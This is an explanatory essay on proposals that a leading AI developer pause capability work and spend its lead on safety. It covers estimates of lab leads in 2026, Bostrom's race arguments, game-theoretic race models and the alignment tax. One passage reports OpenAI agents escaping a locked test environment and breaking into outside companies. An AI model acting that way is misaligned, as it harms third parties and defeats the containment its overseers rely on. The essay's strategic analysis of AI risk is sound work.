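# Proposals that a leading AI developer should spend its lead on safety

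## What a lead is, and the argument for spending it

Several writers on AI strategy have proposed that the developer with the most capable AI systems should use its lead over rivals to make those systems safe. As it neared a dangerous capability, it would slow or stop its work on new capabilities and work on safety while its rivals caught up. For example, a developer with a four-month lead might pause for three months just before reaching such a capability, then resume with a one-month lead.

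Most of these writers worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own, against what people want, and people can no longer stop them. Some also worry about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A lead is the time, usually given in months, that the next developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. To spend a lead is to slow or stop capability work while rivals catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in his own name. He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even though one will fall behind. Much of the appeal of both is that a single cautious company can do them without anyone else's agreement. The drawback of burning a lead, he says, is that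 it gives the company no more time than the length of its lead.

Suppose a developer with a lead of L months works at a fraction s of its normal speed for T months, while its rivals continue at their normal speed. It then has a lead of L − (1 − s)T months left. Stopping completely for three months reduces a four-month lead to one month, as does working at half speed for six months. A developer that still holds back once its lead reaches zero has dropped out of the race in Carlsmith's sense.

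### The gaps in 2026

Nobody can observe a lead directly, because its definition depends on what a rival would need in the future. The evidence for one consists of statements from insiders and estimates from past results.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei had a reason to stress how small the gaps are, since he was presenting Anthropic's six-week delay as a large concession.

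Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides an independent estimate using an index that combines many benchmark results into a single measure of capability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. Among models released up to 2 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5 points, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.8 points lower. That gap equals about three weeks and is far inside the margin of error, which for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. The best models from Google, Meta and xAI were roughly eight to nine points, or about seven months, behind Fable 5, and the Chinese developer Moonshot was ahead of all three.

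"A few months apart" describes the two front-runners well but the five large US developers as a group rather poorly. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) had already made the same distinction in May, with OpenAI and Anthropic setting the pace and the other three spending billions without comparable success.

A lead can also be measured by how long a rival took to match a given model, which is closer to the definition. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic passed its score on 9 June, 47 days later. But this measure is sensitive to what counts as matching. Anthropic came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro eight weeks after its release but took four months to pass it, and the index doesn't show which of these periods was OpenAI's lead.

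Leads have become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reported the finding in July 2026, adds that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That median is for individual models, and a company's lead can last longer because first place often passes between two models of the same developer. The four record-holders from December 2025 to April 2026 were all OpenAI's.

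Rankings also disagree about who is in front. In March 2026, an OpenAI model topped Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI came fourth among US companies on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between pairs of answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 1,503 points there, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the chess formula that inspired such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100.

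On any of these readings, neither front-runner could count on four months to spend in the summer of 2026.

### Leads of other kinds

All of these figures concern released models, and a company can be further ahead than its products show. Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote, as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lead it gave up appears to have been in public releases. Withholding a finished model leaves time to test it and guard against misuse, but if the developer keeps building its next model in the meantime, its lead in capability, which is the lead the proposal concerns, does not shrink.

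Sales are an even worse guide to the size of a lead. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, although one of the six or a close competitor can be only months behind in capability. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on one large marketplace between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A company with nearly all the customers may therefore have a lead of very few months, and it has more to lose by spending that lead on safety.

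The size of a capability lead can also depend on which capability is measured. By Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models trail by four months overall but by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether it can safely stop needs to know its lead in the capability it fears.

A country's lead is the gap between its best systems and those of the nearest rival country, and it can be much longer than the lead of any company inside it. Anthropic was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI on the August figures, so it could have stopped alone for about that long before losing its lead. If every US developer had stopped together, the limit would have been the gap to China, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023.

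### What shortens a lead without any pause

The fastest way to lose a lead is through theft of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A rival that steals them and has the hardware to run the model immediately gains the leader's present capability, which by definition ends the lead. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary disk, though Tom's Hardware notes that one recommended set-up for running the model uses 64 or more specialised chips.

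Published methods erode a lead more slowly. A rival that reads how the leader solved a problem doesn't have to find the solution itself. *Stopping dangerous AI*, an unfinished draft on what developers could do to slow dangerous progress, therefore lists publishing less and guarding information alongside pausing. Staff who move to a rival also take know-how with them. Within ten days in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design beneath today's language models), left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

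Competitors can also narrow a lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and that Chinese models, until then three to six months behind, might fall nine months behind if such defences held. Several Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and the nine-month figure is a loose estimate that also reflects tighter export controls. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so competitors can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

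A rival can also speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a rival four months behind doubled its speed in the same way, it would reach the leader's current position in two months.

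These losses continue during a pause, when the leader cannot make up for them by moving further ahead as it normally would. The opening example, in which a developer waits three months and resumes one month ahead, is therefore the best case.

### The argument in five premises

The case for getting ahead and then spending the lead needs all of the following:

1. A careful developer will be ahead.
2. It can recognise the dangerous point before passing it.
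3. Time spent there lowers risk more than time spent earlier.
4. Rivals will not overtake it while it waits, or will do less harm if they do.
5. It will in fact stop.

Authors emphasize different premises. Anthropic's "race to the top", its name for drawing rivals into safer practices by example and through competition for staff and customers, relies most on the first premise. Amodei admits that this method works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that it could set its example from second place. Amodei concedes that second place works to some extent. If so, the lead itself has to justify the effort to be ahead, and first place has changed hands too often for anyone to promise that the careful company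 will hold it when it matters.

The second premise, about recognising the dangerous point, underlies most of the scenario by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, in which a company sees that world-changing AI is close. It also underlies the later plans that name a moment to stop. Events in 2026 provide evidence both for and against it. Anthropic found, before releasing Mythos, that the model could discover and exploit long-hidden software flaws. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts both cases. Both companies learned what their models could do after building them. Faster progress makes the dangerous point harder to recognise because it leaves less time between a harmless model and a dangerous one.

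The case made in 2022 for buying time, meaning any action by anyone that delays dangerous AI, depends most on the third premise, that time gained late is worth more than time gained early. *Stopping dangerous AI* takes the same view and calls slowing near the end particularly important. Carlsmith gives the plausible reason that AI systems may by then do much of the safety research, whereas human researchers are scarce and slow. But this reason is in tension with the second premise, because the longer a developer waits to stop, the more it relies on knowing when AI will become dangerous.

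The fourth premise, about rivals, bears the most weight in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early account of a leading project, and in the comparison of a lead with the alignment tax, the extra cost of building a system safely. Proposals to spend a country's lead depend on it too. It can be put as a small calculation. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the leader presses on, p the risk if it pauses and stays ahead, v the risk if a rival overtakes it, and q the chance that a rival does. Pausing lowers the total risk when

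(1 − q)p + qv < r.

In an illustration about two countries, Carlsmith puts the risk of extinction at 50% if one's own side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, and at 60% if the competitor does. If a pause would cut the 50% to 40%, pausing is safer as long as the chance of losing first place is below one half. If it would cut the risk only to 48%, that chance must be below one sixth. With a three-week lead, a three-month pause would make the chance of losing first place very large. But if the rival's system would be less dangerous than the leader's own hurried one, pausing lowers the risk whatever that chance is, which is the second half of the premise. This calculation leaves out who holds power afterwards, which Carlsmith also takes into account.

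Promises to pause under stated conditions depend on the fifth premise, and the delays of 2026 are the first real evidence on it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking for a way to slow the whole field. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to an "option to buy time" and to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country. Axios interprets this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone loses. Carlsmith thinks this view is too bleak, because a developer that fears catastrophe may want to hold back if the others do. The case is harder for a lone leader, which spends its lead while the others keep going.

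Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run the company says it delayed. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

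## Bostrom's leading project and a model of a race

### Six months ahead in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. His answer depends on how long a lead lasts compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For evidence on leads, he compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first had each of six strategic technologies. The gaps were about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching satellites, 1 for launching people, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, a project with a lead of about that length would finish it before its nearest rival began one. If it lasted decades, several projects would go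 through it at the same time.

His worked example lies between those extremes, with a year-long takeoff and a leader six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months and explosive for the last three, once the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival enters the explosive phase. It is still six months ahead, but it now has a superintelligence while its rival has a system not far above human level. A leader that pauses just before the explosive phase therefore gives up a much larger advantage than the number of months suggests.

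Bostrom thinks a project in that position might disable its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He describes a lead spent on safety when he discusses whole brain emulation, which means running copies of human brains as software. If the first emulations are cooperative and cautious, and run 100,000 times faster than a human brain, a six-month lead would give them 50,000 subjective years to work out how to keep a superintelligence under control. Six months is ample only because the emulations are so fast, so the example doesn't show what human researchers could do in that time.

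Bostrom says a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival doesn't exist. The Allies, for example, built the atomic bomb as fast as they did partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. Bostrom expects at least a mild race towards superintelligence, and thinks most of the harm would come from developers cutting their precautions. He also warns that a country falling behind might attack the leader's project, and that the leader, expecting this, might strike first. His main remedy is collaboration between projects.

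### How openness removes the pause

In 2017 Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked what would happen if developers released their code and findings as they went. His argument that this would take away a leader's chance to pause has five steps:

1. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them then work near the frontier, and the last stages of the race are closer.
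2. Part of the control mechanism may depend on the particular system, so that nobody can invent or install it until the rest of that system is highly developed.
3. The leader would then have to stop making the system smarter while it did this work. Bostrom supposes that the work takes six months.
4. In a close race, a rival would take the lead within those six months. The careful team would lose its place and possibly its influence over what happens next.
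5. The more teams there are near the frontier, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Bostrom offers only as a possibility. If developers could finish the control work in advance on weaker systems, the leader would need no pause at the end and a close race would matter less. If he is right about step 2, a six-month pause is long compared with the 2026 gap of about four months, and a leader that took one could fall behind even the best open-weight models.

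A large enough lead could also let a developer use a safe system for a while even if it ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The developer could use that time to find a better method, or to arrange global coordination that stops others from launching the unsafe version.

Bostrom supports some openness. He thinks developers should share safety techniques, and that outsiders with access may notice dangers that insiders miss. Developers who expect to share in the benefits also have less reason to hurry. A project could be open early and become secretive at the critical time, since its early findings would have spread by then anyway. But a project that can reverse its openness isn't committed to sharing advanced AI later, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to want openness.

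### How a gap limits the leader's caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a small mathematical model of how much caution a race allows.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's level of precautions is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

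The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These two values are equal when

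s = Δ/e.

This is the leader's equilibrium level, up to a maximum of 1. More precautions would let the second team overtake it, and fewer would add risk without any benefit.

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is large, at 0.6, the leader's precautions are 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With the same enmity and a small gap of 0.1, its precautions are 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If complete precautions would delay any team by ten months, the two gaps are equivalent to leads of six months and one month.

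If the six-month leader insists on complete precautions anyway, the second team can overtake it with a precaution level just under 0.4. Overtaking is worth about 0.4 to the second team and letting the leader win is worth only 0.2, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to about 60%. This illustrates the earlier premise about rivals, that a leader more careful than its lead allows can make the outcome worse.

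At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly its whole lead on precautions. At lower enmity it can take more precautions than that, because the second team takes some too. With the one-month gap, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the leader's precautions from 0.125 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

### More teams and more information

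Adding teams makes the public case more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the best two teams. With n teams, that gap averages μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. "Racing to the Precipice" also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the greatest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions.

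| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The paper describes the effect of information as surprising, because knowing the gap between teams can make them less careful. A leader that knows it is far ahead feels less pressure to cut precautions. But when the best two teams can see that they are nearly level, both know that a small cut would decide the race. A team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to think that a small cut would change its place.

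Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Bostrom's summary of the model in *Superintelligence* omits these exceptions. He writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, and that each increase in information makes the race worse.

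### What these results depend on

The model has a single winner, and once that team has won, the other teams' precautions no longer matter. This is close to Bostrom's picture of a fast takeoff. The model fits less well with a market in which several developers sell comparable systems and any of them could cause a disaster.

Teams also choose their precautions once, all at the same time, so none of them can pause, watch the others and resume. Suppose instead that the leader in the one-month example chooses first and irrevocably commits to complete precautions. The second team then needs to cut its own precautions only to just under 0.9 to win, and the chance of disaster falls from 87.5% to about 10%. Even the leader prefers this, because a fairly safe victory by its rival is worth 0.18 to it, while racing recklessly is worth only 0.125. A leader with a very small lead may therefore do best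 to drop out, if it can make its commitment believable. The six-month leader has no such reason, because dropping out would reduce its expected value from 0.75 to 0.08. If a third team were close behind, the remaining two would race each other, and much of the benefit could disappear.

Finally, in the model, every precaution slows a developer down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, doubted that this holds in practice, because customers may reward careful companies and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. A participant in the discussion replied that effort should still go where incentives discourage safety, because people can make the most difference there. Both can be right, since developers will take the precautions that benefit them overall whether or not they are racing, and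 the model applies to the rest.

The model also assigns capability at random, so it cannot show whether a careful team should speed up to widen its lead, or how rivals would react if it did.

### Later models

Some later work kept the original structure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for instance, builds on the case in which all capabilities are public. Other papers changed the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race runs over many rounds. Developers who skip safety precautions move faster in each round, but the more often they do so, the more likely they are to suffer a setback.

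*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share the market's benefit in proportion to their speed. A team that cuts corners earns nothing if outsiders find out. If cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, it takes 60% of the benefit against a safe rival instead of half, but a one-in-six chance of exposure cancels that gain. Considering only this part of the payoff, staying careful can be profitable even for a team with no lead.

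In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a leader that pauses and resumes. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate that is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In what they call the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader, motivated only by profit, races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then spends its lead by pausing until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

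Both firms have the same top speed, so distances can be measured in months of full-speed work. If safety advances at half that speed and the leader stops two months above the threshold, safety needs four months to catch up. If the leader is only three months ahead, its rival reaches the same point first, while safety is still half a month short. Under the pacing profile, both firms then pause if they are close enough to the threshold and race if they are not.

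Whether firms behave this way depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and it stops being one when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Unlike in the 2013 model, a close race therefore doesn't force firms to drop all precautions.

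Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on the effect of secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away from pacing more tempting. In the 2013 model, the risk was lowest when nobody knew any team's capability, but teams could not respond to what a rival did. Real developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether they should disclose what their internal models can do.

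The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's about openness. In Gan's model, labs choose how much computing power to put into research, knowing that arriving earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize and that a catastrophe at any lab would hurt them all. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research adds. They would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Each of these limits brings back the situation Bostrom had in mind, where gaps are small but there is still a prize for being first. Bostrom's argument is therefore more relevant to the openness that developers practise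 today.

Gan agrees with the usual result from 2013 that more labs make each lab race harder, as long as the total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs.

He also examines what happens when one lab slows down alone. In his main illustration, three racing labs pass through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. He invented the scenario behind these figures and assumed that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

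## How much of a lead the alignment tax would take

Race models assume that precautions slow a developer down. Writers on AI safety call the actual burden the alignment tax, meaning the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building an aligned system (one that reliably tries to do what people want) rather than an equally useful unaligned one. A developer with a three-month lead stays ahead only if the tax delays it by less than three months.

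### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea without the word "tax" in *aligning adds time*, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every possible corner and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

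He argued mostly by comparing AI with other engineering projects. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, for example, and NASA has paid about 100 times as much per line for almost error-free code. He also expected a careful AI project to build extra parts for monitoring, have people approve the system's major actions, and stop more often to investigate surprises. These comparisons make a long delay plausible, but they can't establish the 50% figure for a technology that nobody had built.

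If he is right, a leader that could finish in twelve months by cutting corners would need at least eighteen to finish carefully, so it would have to be at least six months ahead. A three-month lead would be enough only if the leader could finish within six months by cutting corners.

The earliest use of "alignment tax" in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also names Yudkowsky as the originator and says Christiano made the term popular.

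### Lowering the tax or paying it

LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removes all of a system's usefulness, developers must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. For the cases in between, Christiano says developers can become more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing methods that are easier to align or making existing methods easier to align.

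If a rival is close, being willing to accept the alignment tax isn't enough. A lead gives a developer the ability to accept it, though not the will. A rule that made every developer accept the tax would also give them that ability, because nobody could then get ahead by refusing.

Reducing the alignment tax by a month helps the leader as much as extending its lead by a month. But other developers, including any that overtake the leader, can also use a faster safety method, whereas a longer lead helps only if the careful developer holds it.

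### Performance, development and time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, classified alignment taxes by what the developer gives up.

A performance tax makes the aligned model worse at some task than the unaligned one. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs, while running, to make up the difference. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, since three of the four are extra. (Leike gives 40%, apparently because he counts all four.)

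A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size.

A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no alignment training, into a sufficiently aligned one. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code.

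A lead measured in months most directly offsets the time-to-deployment tax, but a late release shortens the capability lead only if work on the next model is also delayed.

A developer can pay a development tax with money, without using any of its lead, unless money can't buy enough of what it needs. Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. If a developer moves 20% of the computing power it uses for capability research to safety, and its progress is proportional to the computing power left for that research, it loses 2.4 months of progress in a year.

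The developer could instead take computing power for safety research from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In one version of Gan's model, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts that to 51%. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. So in this model a lab can get nearly all of the available reduction without spending its lead. The result depends on how quickly computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody knows. A real lab that served fewer customers would also have less revenue for its next model.

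A lead can offset a performance tax no larger than the lead itself. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. The leader could lose that much performance to safety and still offer a model as good as its rival's. This doesn't use up the lead as long as the tax stays constant and sales don't fall, because the rival gets no closer to the leader's underlying capability.

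However, Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides a safety method's competitiveness into date, cost and performance. In its assessment, training advanced AI to have human values would be fairly cheap and perform very well, but would take longer to get working than other methods. A lead is most useful for a method like that, because the developer mainly needs time.

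### A single cost and a repeated one

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and every developer normally takes ten months to build a model. The table shows the month in which each model is ready, counting from when the leader starts its next model. It covers three cases, in which the alignment tax adds no time to the leader's work, two months to a single model, or two months to every model.

| Model | Leader, no tax | Leader, single tax | Leader, tax on every model | Rival, no tax |
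|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Second | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Third | 30 | 32 | 36 | 33 |

The one-time tax reduces the lead to one month, where it stays. With a tax on every model, the leader is a month ahead on the first model, a month behind on the second and three months behind on the third. In general, a leader that starts L months ahead and spends an extra d months on each model stays ahead only while the number of models is less than L/d.

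The alignment tax shortens the lead only by the extra time the leader spends compared with its rivals. If the rival also spent an extra two months on each model, the leader would stay three months ahead. All developers train their models to follow instructions, so that training shortens the lead only if the leader spends longer on it than its rivals do.

Repeated delays may also get shorter with practice. If each delay were a third of the one before, as when OpenAI went from nine months to three, the leader's delays would be two months, then about three weeks, then about one week. The total would never quite reach three months, so the leader would just stay ahead. Leike warns against this extrapolation. More capable models will eventually need new techniques, particularly once they do work that people find hard to evaluate, and developers will then have to build new infrastructure.

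Monitoring uses computing power for as long as the work continues. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models took roughly an additional 20% of the computing power used to run them. The company said it would not bill customers for this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's work, and computing power was the only limit on its speed, a ten-month cycle would take twelve months, as in the table. The actual delay should be smaller, because OpenAI requires this monitoring only for certain uses of its more capable models.

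Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that developers can improve safeguards incrementally along with their models. That would make any one failure easier to correct. It would also spread the tax over many models, so a leader would need rivals to bear a similar tax more than it would need one long pause.

Leike's 2022 post also separates one-time from repeated costs when discussing the use of AI for alignment research. In one case, each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of new alignment work. If that work would normally cost 1% of developing the new model, a 1,000% performance tax on the AI doing it raises the cost to only 11%. This works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's, since otherwise the taxes compound.

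In the other case, researchers need to find one solution that works however capable AI becomes. Even a hundredfold tax might then be acceptable, as long as people can raise enough to cover the total cost in time.

Both calculations are in money, but a developer that could afford either sum could still run out of time. Leike says that if alignment fell behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem. A leader can avoid that problem while its lead lasts.

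### A tax that varies with capability

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the tax change as a technology becomes more capable, where this section has so far treated it as a fixed number of months. For each level of capability, he asks how much total investment in safety would avert the danger. He measures investment in safety and in capability in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the safety tax is the ratio between them.

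If a problem has a lasting solution, the required investment in safety stops growing once someone finds it. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work in much larger buildings than the first ones that used them. The required investment keeps growing if the problem keeps changing, as in computer security. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solve noisy signals, for example, but they make every message slightly longer.

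Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle:

1. A weak technology does little harm, so it needs little investment in safety.
2. A fully mature technology has a constant tax, because nobody has anything important left to learn about making it more capable or safer.
3. Before maturity, developers must pay for safety research as well as for applying the results, so the tax can exceed its final level.

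He allows that the curve could have several peaks, or none above its final level if safety research finishes early. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Nobody has measured this curve, and he notes that advances in AI could change it.

If the alignment tax peaks at some point, a developer's lead at that point matters more than its lead today. Suppose that safety work equal to 10% of capability work has been enough so far, but the requirement suddenly rises to 50%. A developer that has done 100 units of capability work and 10 of safety work now needs another 40 units of safety work before it can continue safely. If it can do 10 units a month, it must stop capability work for four months. A six-month lead would cover this pause, but a three-month lead would not.

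Doing some of the safety work in advance would shorten the stop. But Cotton-Barratt notes that some of it may be impossible to start until a certain capability exists, a premise that Bostrom's argument about openness also depends on. In that case, a developer that spends its lead while the tax is low may have none left when the tax peaks. Saving the lead is also risky, because rivals can reduce it by speeding up or stealing the model. This uncertainty makes it harder to choose a stopping point.

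The shape of the peak matters as well as its height. A sudden rise gives the leader little time to prepare, and a long peak or a high final tax would draw on the lead repeatedly and eventually exhaust it, however large it was. The height depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and thinks the curves for AI may be far apart because we may have little idea how hard the problem is. A lead that is ample for cutting the risk to 10% could then be far too short for cutting it to 1%.

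### Whether the tax is positive at all

Some alignment work makes products better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the best case is therefore a tax below zero, in which alignment makes a system more capable. InstructGPT is the standard example. Leike reports that people on average preferred a version of it with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Companies would do this work even without a lead, since they would lose customers if they stopped.

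However, this kind of training teaches a model to be helpful as well as safe. One reader of the post replied that dropping the safety part would probably make the model even more capable, and that checking whether an action is ethical takes at least a little extra time. Another pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if safe transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) remains harder to build than a dangerous version. The post's authors accepted this second point. It matters a great deal for a leading developer, because its lead has to cover the difference between building the safe version and building the dangerous one.

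Experiments since 2025 have given mixed results. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training models to reason step by step before answering made them less safe, and that later safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability somewhat. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that researchers can reduce such losses but that a slight one remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to reduce them, which is to leave the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training.

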